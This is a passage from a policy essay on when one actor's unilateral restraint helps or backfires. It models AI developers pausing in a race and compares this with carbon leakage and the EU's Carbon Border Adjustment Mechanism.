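So far the comparison has been between states of affairs at a single moment. An ideal can also be a long-term goal, which raises the transition problem of which steps, in which order, lead there from present conditions. A. John Simmons discussed this problem in a 2010 article, using three tests from Rawls: a step towards justice should be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. By "effective" Simmons meant effective in eventually bringing about the ideal, so a reform can pass that test even if it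 makes things less just for a time, and an immediate gain in justice is not enough to pass it.

The polluting monopoly shows both possibilities. Welfare starts at 12 a year, and would be 12.5 with both competition and the pollution tax. Suppose the subsidy is politically impossible and the government needs a year between the two reforms. If it brings in the tax first, welfare falls to 9.375 for that year, and the gain of 0.5 a year from having both reforms takes a little over five years to make up the loss. If it brings in competition first, welfare falls to 8 and making up the loss takes eight years. The neighbours would also suffer twice as much pollution in the first year, which bears on whether that order is morally permissible. If the second reform never comes, either first step is a mistake, because welfare stays below 12.

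Now suppose the monopolist offers to fit a filter, at no cost to anyone, that cuts the damage from 3 to 2.9 per unit. In return, the government must promise never to tax the firm or let in competitors. Welfare would rise at once to 12.4, but the promise would permanently rule out the ideal of 12.5.

It isn't obvious that the government should refuse. Even with the tax first, the two reforms would take about thirty years to overtake the filter in total welfare. Gerald Gaus, in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), thought that anyone who believes in an ideal will sooner or later have to choose like this between pursuing it and making a nearby improvement. He pictured possible societies as a landscape in which similar societies are close together and more just ones are higher up. Where the features of a society interact, the landscape is rugged, so someone who always climbs may end up on a minor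 hill and have to go down to reach the highest peak. We know much more about societies close to our own than about distant ones, so Gaus was wary of giving up an improvement we can be fairly sure of for an ideal we may have misjudged.

Simmons would reply that we can't decide much from a hill's height until we know whether it lies on the way to the peak. The two disagree largely about how much anyone can know about the route. In the monopoly example the numbers are given, so the government can work out how long the loss will last and what follows it. Reformers who can't say roughly what the second step is, or who would take it, have a weak case for asking anyone to put up with the first.

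### One developer's pause

For the November company, pill A is its own two-month wait and pill B is the same wait by its rivals. The possible side effect of pill A is that the company falls behind rivals that didn't wait. If they waited too, there would be little or no side effect, which is why waiting can look much better when companies do it together than when one does it alone.

The wait is more like the ankle rub if most of the danger from a badly secured model comes from that model alone. Moving a few engineers to security work is closer to the rub than waiting two months, because it gives rivals less opportunity to get ahead.

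To decide between the two, the company would have to estimate how much danger the wait removes from its own model, how much its rivals gain because of the wait, and how much more dangerous those gains are in the rivals' hands. The last estimate matters because, if the rivals are about as careful as the company, losing customers to them hurts its shareholders without doing the world much harm. A company that says its pause would backfire by helping its rivals is therefore also claiming to be more careful than they are, and it is hardly a neutral judge of that. Even if the claim is true, the safety gained from its own model could outweigh the safety lost to rivals, as with a pill whose side effects are mild.

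After the two months, a pause that made things slightly worse at first might persuade a rival or a legislature to act, and so bring pill B into stock. It might instead leave the company too weak to influence anyone. In Simmons's terms, the company would need some reason to think its pause likely to be effective, and hoping that others will follow is a weak reason by itself. Rivals' responses when a developer actually paused would be better evidence, though their response to a few weeks' delay may not show how they would respond to a long one.

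## Two developers in a race: when one pause raises total risk

A small model can combine the danger one developer removes by pausing alone, the advantage its rivals gain, and the extra danger of their systems. The model's numbers are only illustrative because nobody has reliable estimates of the real values.

Suppose a careful developer and one rival are each trying to build a system so powerful that only the first one matters. Let p be the careful developer's chance of finishing first. Let a be the probability of a catastrophe if it does, and b the probability if the rival finishes first. The total risk is

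P = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

| What the developers do | p | a | b | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go at full speed | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.150 |
| The careful one waits, the rival carries on | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.155 |
| The careful one waits, the rival slows a little | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.141 |
| The careful one moves some staff to safeguards | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.142 |
| Both hold back | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 |

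If the careful developer waits while its rival carries on, its own system becomes twice as safe, but the total risk rises slightly because the less careful rival is now more likely to finish first. Moving a few staff to safeguards leaves the total risk lower than either a long wait or full speed would. If both developers hold back, the risk falls to 0.05 whoever wins.

The rival might slow down because it has less to copy. Developers learn from each other's papers and products, and there are fewer of these when one developer stops. If the rival then takes longer and builds a slightly safer system, the careful developer's pause can lower total risk. In this example, b only has to fall from 0.20 to about 0.19 to cancel the harm, so whether the pause raises or lowers total risk can depend on a small response that would be hard to predict.

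In general, waiting alone raises total risk when the chance of finishing first that the developer gives up, multiplied by the extra danger of the rival's system, is greater than the chance it keeps, multiplied by the reduction in its own system's danger. Here the first product is 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.020 and the second is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, so total risk rises by 0.005.

Rearranging the condition gives the share of its chance of winning that the developer can lose before waiting raises total risk. If waiting lowers its own risk from a to a′, that share is (a − a′)/(b − a′), which is one third here. The developer loses two fifths of its chance (from 0.5 to 0.3), so waiting raises total risk. The developer could lose 71 per cent of its chance if the rival were nearly as careful (b = 0.12), but only 11 per cent if the rival were reckless (b = 0.50). If the rival were at least as careful as the developer,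 waiting would not raise total risk however much of its chance the developer lost.

### When each system is a separate danger

The formula changes if both systems get built and either can cause a catastrophe by itself. If the two dangers are independent, the total risk is

P = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

With a = 0.10 and b = 0.20, the total risk is 0.28. If the careful developer waits and cuts a to 0.05, the total falls to 0.24, regardless of who finishes first. The two developers' precautions are still not quite separable, because cutting a does less good when b is high, but this can only shrink the benefit. Waiting would raise the total risk only if it made the rival's system dangerous enough to push b above about 0.24.

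The second-best worry applies only when one developer's restraint changes who gets to cause the harm or how careful the other developer is. Whether this happens in practice depends on the harm. The first-system formula suits a system that lets its owner stop anyone else from building one, or one whose failure would be final. A model that breaks into other people's computers during testing, or gives a hospital dangerously bad advice, is better described as an independent danger, because a rival's later model can do the same things.

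Misuse often fits neither formula. Someone who wants help with a poison needs only one model that will give it, so the total risk is close to that of whichever developer has the weakest safeguards. A careful developer that withholds its model may reduce the risk very little, but it also does little harm. The same can be true of theft if the thief would settle for the rival's model. The November company is worried partly about theft and partly about unreliable behaviour, and it could wait because of much of that risk without having to predict who would win a race.

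*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a race under both kinds of assumption. One country leads another by six months as both move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes the leader 18 months. In one version, the danger ends for everyone when the first country finishes, perhaps because it uses its system defensively. In the other, each country's programme stays dangerous until that country finishes. The table gives the probability of a catastrophe when the leader adopts various forms of restraint and the follower keeps racing.

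| What the leader does | Danger ends with first finisher | Both run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and serves customers instead | 71% | 96% |
| Spends 5% of computing power on capabilities and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Slows down whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
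| Lets its researchers use only older models | 87% | 97% |

The risk ceiling and the older-model rule both clearly backfire. The ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's systems alone from 75 to 65 per cent, and the older-model rule lowers it to 68. But both slow the leader near the end, when the systems are most dangerous, and give the follower time to catch up. Under the ceiling, the follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47. Amodei's proposal to make new models wait before they are allowed to help with research is a rule of the older-model kind, so this result deserves some attention, though it depends on the length of the lag and on a follower ignoring the rule. When both programmes run to completion, no form of restraint in the table raises the risk above the 99 per cent of an unrestrained race.

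The 12-month pause does so well partly because it comes at the start, when the leader's system is least dangerous, and because 12 months is almost exactly as long as the leader can stop without losing its place. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines the timing of a pause for a single developer. While the developer waits, its current model remains in use and can still do damage, but its stock of chips keeps growing, so it later passes through the dangerous stages more quickly. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated hazard and prevents 0.201 afterwards. The two effects balance if the pause starts around month 13, and a pause that starts later adds more hazard than it prevents. So a pause that comes too late may fail even to lower a.

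These percentages rest on assumptions and aren't forecasts. The 75 per cent risk of an unrestrained programme and the 18-month timetable are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumed that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. He also assumed that the follower doesn't change its research plans in response to the pause. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulations, and says he checked its output. The exercise does show that, in one coherent model, restraint with similar aims can cut the total risk by more than half or raise it close to certainty, depending on when it slows the leader.

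### How far a pause moves the odds

In the first-system formula, the result depends most on how much a pause reduces p, which in turn depends on how close the developers are. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The AI Futures Project proposed a lead of four to eight months for a leading country, and thought its follower would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. These figures are informed guesses.

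In Gan's model, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up because it depends heavily on copying. It closes about 11 per cent of the gap each month by picking up what the leader has discovered, which at first accounts for 81 per cent of its progress. As the gap narrows there is less to copy, and in the end the follower has to rely on its own slower research. A follower that kept pace with the leader entirely through its own research would catch up in six months, and one with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months. Rivals within one country may be closer to the 4.4-month case than to the 12-month one, so a company that pauses may have less time before its rival catches up than a country might have.

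Even if we knew the exact lead, we couldn't calculate p, because nobody knows when either developer will reach a decisive system. Suppose the careful developer and its rival expect to finish at the same time, and the difference between their finishing dates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months. They then finish within six months of each other about two times in three. A two-month wait has the following effect, keeping a = 0.10 before the wait, a = 0.05 after it, and b = 0.20.

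| Standard deviation of the gap | p after a two-month wait | Total risk (0.150 without the wait) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25 | 0.162 |
| 6 months | 0.37 | 0.145 |
| 12 months | 0.43 | 0.135 |

With these risks, the two-month wait does harm only if the standard deviation is less than about 4.6 months. A wait that short will seldom decide who builds the first decisive system if such systems are years away, but it probably will if they are weeks away. So a developer that says it can't pause because it would lose the race is implying that the finish is near, unless pausing would set it back much more than two months, for instance by driving away investors or its best engineers.

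The effect of a pause also depends on whether the careful developer is ahead or behind. With the six-month standard deviation, if it is three months ahead, waiting reduces its chance of finishing first from 0.69 to 0.57, and the total risk falls from 0.131 to 0.115. If it is three months behind, its chance falls from 0.31 to 0.20 and the total risk stays at about 0.17. The leader loses more percentage points but a smaller share of its original chance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states choosing between racing and pausing, similarly distinguishes between a frontrunner that may pause from a position of strength and a laggard tempted to cut corners.

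### How careful will the rival be?

So far b has mostly been a fixed number, but in most formal models of races, a developer's carefulness depends on its position and on what the others do.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of this kind. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

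If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, there is an equilibrium in which every team chooses s = µ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. No team can do better by changing only its own choice. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent risk of disaster, and five teams each choose 0.2, which gives an 80 per cent risk. Halving the enmity, e, removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent for five.

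Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions imply what would happen if one team committed itself to complete safety, a case they didn't examine. Take two teams with µ = e = 1. If the other team keeps its safety at 0.5, the committed team wins only one time in eight, yet the total risk still falls from 50 to 44 per cent. If the other team knows about the commitment and responds optimally, it raises its own safety to about 0.82, because it no longer has to take such large risks to win, and the total risk falls to about 12 per cent. Restraint lowers the risk here, even though the committed team still loses about two times in three, because the two teams start out equally careless and no careful developer gives way to a worse one.

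The result is different if everyone's capability is public. The strongest team then wins, and it takes as much care as it can without giving the second team a reason to try to overtake it. Its safety therefore equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3. It would then have a 0.3 chance of a success worth 1, which is no better for it than a 0.6 chance of a rival's success worth 0.5. The leader's safety drops to 0.4 if the lead shrinks to 0.2, and rises to 0.8 if the second team falls back and the lead grows to 0.4.

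A trailing company's pause might do good by easing the pressure on the leader, even if the trailing company was unlikely to finish first. A leader's pause could do harm by letting a competitor catch up. This seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, in which the leader would lose less by pausing, but there the pause made the leader's own system safer whatever happened to its lead. In this model the leader gives up safety as soon as its lead shrinks, which is true of some companies but not of one that would keep its precautions while losing.

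In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe also studied the effect of a shrinking lead. In their model, two states can each deploy a risky technology immediately or wait until they have learned to make it safer. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up with the leader, so a pause that let it catch up would increase the risk. But a highly hostile laggard that is close to the leader will risk deploying an unsafe version while it is still behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. The same pause could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how much the laggard fears losing to the leader.

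*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate money, but also a growing risk of a loss, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent in different versions. Players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. The planned comparison between the three levels of risk found no clear difference. The players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment may be a poor guide to how a company behaves when it endangers everybody. Still, it gives some reason to expect that a leader's pause would make a trailing rival less reckless, and that the leader might become more reckless if the pause put it behind.

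The same limitation applies to models by The Anh Han and colleagues, starting with *To regulate or not* (2019). In these evolutionary models, strategies that earn more tend to spread through a population. Safe teams take precautions that lower their payoffs, while unsafe teams develop faster but run a risk that falls only on themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) applies the approach to populations in which not everyone competes with everyone else. These models can help explain when carelessness spreads, but they don't show whether one team's restraint makes everyone else safer, because they include no danger to bystanders.

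*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that two parties racing to build artificial general intelligence will behave as if there were no risk of catastrophe, however large the risk is. The loss would be the same whoever caused it, so it cancels out when a party compares deploying now with letting the other go first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that an opponent's behaviour isn't fixed, because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If so, a pause might lower b even without an agreement. The two papers disagree partly about whether each party expects the other to press on regardless, and the other's conduct is evidence of whether it will.

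### Several rivals and shared safety research

With more developers, one developer's choice matters less in either direction. If the careful developer starts with a 10 per cent chance of finishing first and loses two fifths of that chance by waiting, the total risk in the first-system model rises by only 0.001, compared with 0.005 when its chance was 50 per cent. b then represents the carefulness of the rivals that would take its place, which aren't necessarily the most reckless in the field. If Anthropic slowed down and Google moved into the lead, for example, b would represent Google's carefulness.

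More rivals may also make everyone race harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that compete for a commercial prize while the dangers of their systems add up. Each company counts only its own share of the danger but gets the full benefit of arriving early. In the main scenario, companies use 11 per cent of their computing power to improve capabilities when there are two of them, 50 per cent when there are three, and the maximum of 95 per cent when there are four or more.

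Gan then makes one of the three companies almost stop its capability research. The other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of a catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. If a rule made all three almost stop, the probability would fall to 6 per cent, so one company acting alone achieves about a quarter of that reduction. This modest benefit is what one would expect when each company's system is dangerous on its own.

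The rivals' response could go the other way. When one company drops back, its chance of winning the prize passes to the others. They then have a reason to be cautious, because they have more to lose from a catastrophe, and a reason to hurry, because they are in a closer contest with each other. In Gan's model, a small amount of restraint by one company makes the others more cautious if the prize is large enough compared with what each company is worth without it. In a three-company race, the threshold is a prize worth three times as much, which is the value Gan chose. With a smaller prize, slight restraint by one company would make the others speed up.

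A careful developer can also affect b through its safety research, which may strengthen or weaken the case for waiting. Suppose it can do useful safety research only on the strongest models, and its rival would have adopted the results. If waiting interrupts this work and b rises from 0.20 to 0.22, total risk in the original example rises to 0.169. If the developer instead uses the two months to learn something its rival adopts, and b falls to 0.18, total risk is 0.141, the same as when the rival slowed because it had less to copy.

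In the two-country simulations, when both programmes run to completion, a 12-month pause by the leader leaves a 94 per cent risk if the follower learns nothing from the leader's safety work, and a 47 per cent risk if the follower adopts half of it. Without a pause, the same sharing lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent, so the pause and the sharing reduce risk much more together than either does alone. However, Gan assumes that a paused leader can learn about safety as productively as one that keeps building stronger models. Someone who fears an interruption would dispute that assumption.

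Sharing can also help less than expected because people may respond to a safer technology by using more dangerous versions of it or developing it faster, as drivers might speed up in a safer car. *Safety Not Guaranteed* found that this response can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety improvements when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest versions. When Gan raised the productivity of safety research by several different amounts in the three-company model, the companies raced faster, which cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain.

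## Carbon leakage: cutting emissions alone

Nobody has yet observed a race to a decisive AI system, so models of such races rest on guesses about how rivals would respond. Climate policy raises a similar problem, but there are data on the responses. When the European Union charges its factories for the carbon dioxide they emit, some of the emissions it prevents at home may occur instead in countries that charge nothing. Economists call this carbon leakage and have tried to predict and measure it for more than thirty years.

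The leakage rate is the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. If Europe cuts its emissions by 100 million tonnes and this causes emissions elsewhere to rise by 20 million, the leakage rate is 20 per cent and global emissions fall by 80 million tonnes. Any leakage makes acting alone less effective, but the policy raises global emissions only if the rate is above 100 per cent.

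### How emissions move abroad

A European steelmaker that pays for its carbon emissions has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't, and may lose orders to it. A company with plants in several countries may shift production to those where emissions cost less. Or it may keep production where it is for now and build its next plant abroad, which economists call investment leakage.

Emissions can also leak through fuel prices, even if no factory loses business. If Europe burns less coal and gas, world prices fall and people elsewhere burn more. This effect is strongest when fuel producers keep extracting almost as much at the lower price, because buyers elsewhere then take most of the fuel that Europe stops buying.

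A carbon price can also reduce emissions it doesn't cover. It encourages companies to develop cleaner technology, which can spread to countries without a carbon price. *Negative Leakage* (Baylis, Fullerton and Karney, 2014) describes another possibility in a model of a two-sector economy. When the carbon tax on one sector rises, that sector replaces fuel with clean inputs such as labour and machinery. It may draw these away from the other sector, which then shrinks and emits less. This happens only if the taxed sector can replace fuel and its customers don't switch too readily to the other sector's goods.

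Negative leakage makes a carbon tax more effective, but does not necessarily reduce its welfare cost. *Leakage, Welfare, and Cost-Effectiveness of Carbon Policy*, by the same three economists, shows that every case of negative leakage in their model involves a loss of welfare, before counting the benefit of lower emissions.

### Forecasts and measurements

Most forecasts of leakage come from computable general equilibrium models, which represent the world's industries and trade as a large system of supply and demand equations. Results from different models are hard to compare because their builders use different data and ask different questions. In *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy*, Böhringer, Rutherford and Balistreri (2012) reported results from several teams that used the same base data and simulated the same policy, in which a group of developed countries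 cut enough to reduce global emissions by 10 per cent. The teams' estimates of leakage ranged from 5 to 19 per cent, with a mean of 12.

Forecasts vary more across a wider set of studies. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 25 modelling studies with leakage rates from −8 to 90 per cent and a mean of 27. The mean isn't a best estimate for any particular policy, because the studies range from single American states to large groups of countries. Forecast leakage tends to be lower when a policy covers more of the world's emissions, by nearly five percentage points for every extra ten points covered. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28 per cent to 3 if China joins the EU's effort.

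Studies that measure leakage after the fact have concentrated on the EU Emissions Trading System, which since 2005 has required power stations and large factories to hold a tradable allowance for each tonne they emit. In *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, Naegele and Zaklan (2019) looked for leakage in trade. If European manufacturers were losing business to places without a carbon price, the emissions from making Europe's imports should have been higher. They found no evidence of leakage with any of four measures of how strict the system was, either in net trade or in trade between pairs of countries.

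*Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) tests for leakage within companies. It uses regional emissions data from 2007 to 2014 for 1,122 multinationals, 261 of which owned plants covered by the EU's emissions trading system. If those 261 had moved production abroad to avoid the carbon price, the European share of their emissions should have fallen relative to the share at companies the system didn't cover. It did not, and the results rule out a leakage rate above 14 per cent. The regulated companies appear to have cut emissions outside Europe too.

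Multinationals are a good place to look for carbon leakage because they already have factories abroad and can move production more easily than most companies. But looking within multinationals would miss cases where a European steelmaker loses orders to an unrelated foreign one.

Other studies have found some leakage. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, an OECD working paper covering heavy industry in 140 countries, estimates that leakage through trade offset about 13 per cent of the emissions cuts that carbon prices had produced at cement and steel plants. Wang (2025) found that imports of carbon-intensive inputs from emerging economies grew faster for a time after European carbon policy tightened, and that the effect peaked after two years. Chen and colleagues pooled the measured results and found no significant effect on trade in goods or on emissions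 within companies, but found that investment had moved away from places with emissions trading.

Leakage may be worst in the United States electricity sector, where a state that prices carbon can easily import power from a neighbour that doesn't. Chen and colleagues cite one estimate of 45 per cent leakage from California's system. Another study put American leakage at 42 per cent, but noted that exports of the coal that power stations no longer burned might push the total above 100 per cent.

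### Why the forecasts look higher

The system these researchers studied was mild. The carbon price averaged about €10 a tonne in Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' data, and factories received most of their allowances free. Even in 2025, according to DevelopmentAid, iron and steel companies got about 90 per cent of their allowances free, which reduced their effective carbon cost to around €7 a tonne. The modelling teams, by contrast, simulated a policy strong enough to cut global emissions by a tenth.

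Forecasts and measurements also cover different kinds of leakage. A fall in the world price of coal affects regulated and unregulated companies alike, so comparing them can't show how much extra coal anyone burned because of it. Economy-wide models include that effect, but they often assume that capital can't move between countries, so they leave out the investment leakage that researchers have since observed.

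A forecast of 12 per cent is compatible with a study that rules out anything above 14, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. The European evidence does not show how companies will respond to a high carbon price without free allowances, and recent data has not settled this. Willemaers (2025), in *Cutting Free Allocation Cuts Emissions*, studied the period after the EU tightened the rules for free allowances in 2021, but had no data on the same companies' plants outside the system and so could not establish leakage or rule it out.

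### Cutting before the talks

So far the rest of the world has responded mainly through markets, but governments also choose how to respond. *Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) distinguishes leakage from free riding, in which a country emits more because others have made the problem less urgent.

In *Global environmental problems* (1991), the Norwegian economist Michael Hoel considered two countries, one of which cuts its emissions by more than its own interest requires. If they never negotiate, the other country emits somewhat more in response, so total emissions still fall, but by less than the cut. If they negotiate, a cut made before the talks can leave total emissions higher than they would have been without it.

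An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Countries A and B can each cut up to 40 tonnes of emissions, at a cost of €1.50 a tonne. Each tonne cut by either country is worth €1 to both A and B, so neither would cut anything alone. If both agree to cut 40 tonnes, the total cut is 80 tonnes and each country gets €80 of benefit for €60, so both have reason to agree.

Now suppose A cuts 30 tonnes before the talks as a gesture of goodwill, which leaves it only 10 to offer. If B cut 40 in return, it would pay €60 for €50 of extra benefit, so it refuses. B would cut at most 20 tonnes, which would cost it €30 and bring it €20 of benefit from its own cut and €10 from A's. The total cut is then at most 60 tonnes. A has given away most of what it could have traded, and failed talks would now hurt B less.

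A could have avoided this by offering its cut on condition that B matched it. The loss also depends on B already knowing how much damage a tonne of emissions does. Brandt (2013) considered a country that knows more than others about the damage from pollution. A credible early cut by that country can persuade the others that the damage is severe, so they cut more too and total emissions fall. For this to work, the cut has to be so expensive that a country expecting less damage wouldn't make it.

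Both arguments apply to AI. If talks about a joint pause are likely and rivals want a developer to stop, a developer that stops before the talks may lose something it could have offered in them. But its pause may also convince rivals of the danger more than a warning would, because pausing costs it money. Which effect is larger depends on whether rivals doubt the danger or already believe in it and are holding out for a better deal.

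### Free allowances and a charge at the border

Free allowances are the EU's older remedy for leakage. A steelmaker can sell allowances it doesn't need, so it still gains by cutting emissions. But it can lose free allowances if it closes a plant or produces much less, which gives it a reason to keep producing in the EU. Free allowances depart from the rule that every polluter should pay in full, but the theory of the second best can justify this because foreign polluters don't pay.

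Free allocation has been an expensive remedy for leakage. Bruegel's *Europe’s emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026) reports that it covered more than 90 per cent of industrial emissions, with little regard to which industries were likely to move. The paper cites an estimate that 15 sectors made between €26 billion and €46 billion in windfall profits from 2008 to 2019, partly by charging customers for allowances they had received free. Industrial emissions fell by less than 9 per cent between 2013 and 2022, compared with nearly 30 per cent in the energy sector, where companies pay for most of their allowances. Some of that difference is probably because power is easier to clean up than steel.

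The newer remedy is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which began charging for imports on 1 January 2026. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at a price that follows EU carbon auctions. EUROMETAL's *European Commission announces Q2 2026 CBAM certificate price* (2026) gives the second-quarter price as €75.28 a tonne.

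Importers do not yet pay that price on every tonne, because the EU deducts an amount for the free allowances its own producers still receive, according to Crowell & Moring's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). If a shipment of steel caused 2 tonnes of emissions and free allocation accounts for 1.8 of them, the importer owes about €15 instead of about €151. The EU is phasing in the charge and phasing out free allowances between 2026 and 2034, according to CPB's *European carbon import tax effective against leakage*.

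Economists had simulated a border charge long before the EU introduced one. Böhringer, Rutherford and Balistreri's comparison gives these average results, for a version that also refunds carbon costs to exporters:

| | Cutting alone | Cutting alone with a border adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage rate | 12% | 8% |
| Fall in output of exposed industries at home | 2.8% | 1% |
| Economic losses of countries that cut, relative to those that don't | 3 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

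The charge helps domestic industry more than it reduces leakage, partly because it does nothing to stop fuel from becoming cheaper abroad. It also shifts much of the cost onto countries that made no commitment to cut emissions, which may give them a reason to adopt a carbon price themselves or to start a trade dispute. Böhringer, Dube and colleagues note in *Border Carbon Adjustments Revisited* (2026) that many of these countries are poor and bear less historical responsibility for climate change.

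The EU version has gaps. It gives no refund on exports, so European producers remain exposed in foreign markets, as Bruegel points out. An importer can avoid the charge by importing a finished steel product instead of the steel. A foreign producer can also lower its bill without lowering its emissions by sending its cleanest output to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere, which officials call resource shuffling.

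On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal to close some of these gaps. The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports* reports that the charge would cover 417 more processed products from 2028, and that the deal includes measures against resource shuffling and a procedure for temporary exemptions. SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* reports that the annual value of covered imports would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion. Both sides must still formally adopt the deal.

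### Capability leakage

Capability leakage is the gain in capabilities or market share that rivals make because one developer holds back. Most of the ways carbon leakage happens have a counterpart in AI. Customers, investors and engineers may leave a company that pauses, just as orders may leave a steelmaker that cuts its emissions. If the company buys fewer chips, rivals may get them sooner or more cheaply, just as other buyers use more coal when its price falls. This effect would be large while chip factories sell everything they can make.

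A pause can also cause negative leakage. Rivals may adopt the safety methods the company develops during its pause, or slow down because it publishes less for them to copy. A company that moves its engineers and chips to safety work also keeps them from rivals, who would otherwise use them to build stronger models, much as the taxed sector retains resources in Baylis and colleagues' model. So pausing by reassigning staff should cause less leakage than pausing by laying them off.

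The break-even point differs between carbon and AI, however. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, and because the leakage rate counts tonnes of emissions, it already accounts for some factories being dirtier than others. If one plant cuts its steel output by 100 tonnes and a plant abroad that emits twice as much per tonne of steel makes 50 tonnes more, the leakage rate is 100 per cent. AI capability is more like steel output than emissions, because the same amount may be more dangerous in one company's hands than in another's, and a measure of capability alone leaves out that difference.

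Let ℓ be the share of a developer's reduction in capability that reappears at its rivals, and let d be the danger of a unit of capability at a rival relative to the same unit at the developer. The leakage then offsets a share ℓ × d of the safety gained, and restraint reduces the total danger as long as

ℓ × d < 1, or ℓ < 1/d.

| Danger of a rival's unit (d) | Share of the gain offset by 40% leakage | Leakage rate at which restraint breaks even |
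|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 200% |
| 1 | 40% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 120% | 33% |
| 5 | 200% | 20% |

With 40 per cent leakage, restraint still does some good if rivals are twice as dangerous, and does harm if they are three times as dangerous.

The formula leaves out any improvement in the developer's remaining work. Suppose the developer starts with 10 units of capability, each with a danger of 1. A pause removes 2 units, and rivals add 0.8 units that are three times as dangerous, so total danger rises by 0.4 (2.4 added minus 2 removed). Using the pause to make the remaining 8 units 5 per cent safer would cancel that increase. A pause spent on safety research can therefore reduce total danger at a leakage rate where an idle pause would increase it.

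The analogy is limited because carbon dioxide accumulates gradually, so a little leakage does a little harm. In a race whose first finisher decides the outcome, a rival's small gain could matter enormously if it changes who wins, and otherwise not at all. In the two-developer race model, any chance of winning that one developer loses goes to the other, so the leakage rate is always 100 per cent and only a safer system can make waiting worthwhile.

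Ideas also differ from fuel because several developers can use the same discovery, whereas a tonne of coal can be burned only once. A developer that keeps working can therefore help its rivals advance too, so any estimate of what they gain from its pause has to subtract what they would have learned from that work.

Leakage is hard to measure mainly because researchers have no agreed unit of capability. They could use test scores, computing power or sales, and each would give a different leakage rate. If a company loses ten percentage points of market share by withholding a model, its rivals together gain ten, so leakage measured by market share is always 100 per cent, even if no rival has built a more capable model. Evidence about lost customers is therefore easy for a company to collect but a poor guide to the leakage that matters most for safety. The relative danger d is even harder to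 estimate.

### What a border adjustment for AI could do

A single company can't charge its rivals for being careless, but a government could require every developer that sells in its market to meet its domestic safety rules or pay a charge for falling short. Customers would then have less reason to leave a careful company for one that saves money on safeguards. Large buyers could do something similar by requiring every model they buy to pass the same tests.

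For serious dangers, a condition of sale makes more sense than a charge. The climate charge works because a tonne avoided in one place offsets a tonne emitted in another. A payment does not undo a catastrophe, and a developer that expects to win a decisive race might gladly pay the charge.

Measurement would be a problem in either case. Campolmi, Fadinger and colleagues (2024) point out that even the emissions from making an imported product are very hard to measure, which is why the EU accepts standard values instead of actual ones and limits the charge to a few industries. They propose a different border measure that doesn't need this information. The danger from an AI model has no unit like a tonne of emissions, so a regulator could not assign it a standard value. The regulator could check whether a developer had tested a model or protected its weights, but a developer could take every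 such precaution and still build something dangerous.

A rule about sales also can't cover a model that its developer uses only internally, perhaps to build the next one. It would have little effect on a rival that earns its money in other markets, and none on the chips and engineers that a paused company releases. Developers could do their own resource shuffling by selling a cautious model in the regulated market while training a riskier one elsewhere. A border adjustment might therefore protect a careful company's income without much slowing its rivals' research. It would be most useful against dangers that come from selling a model to the public.

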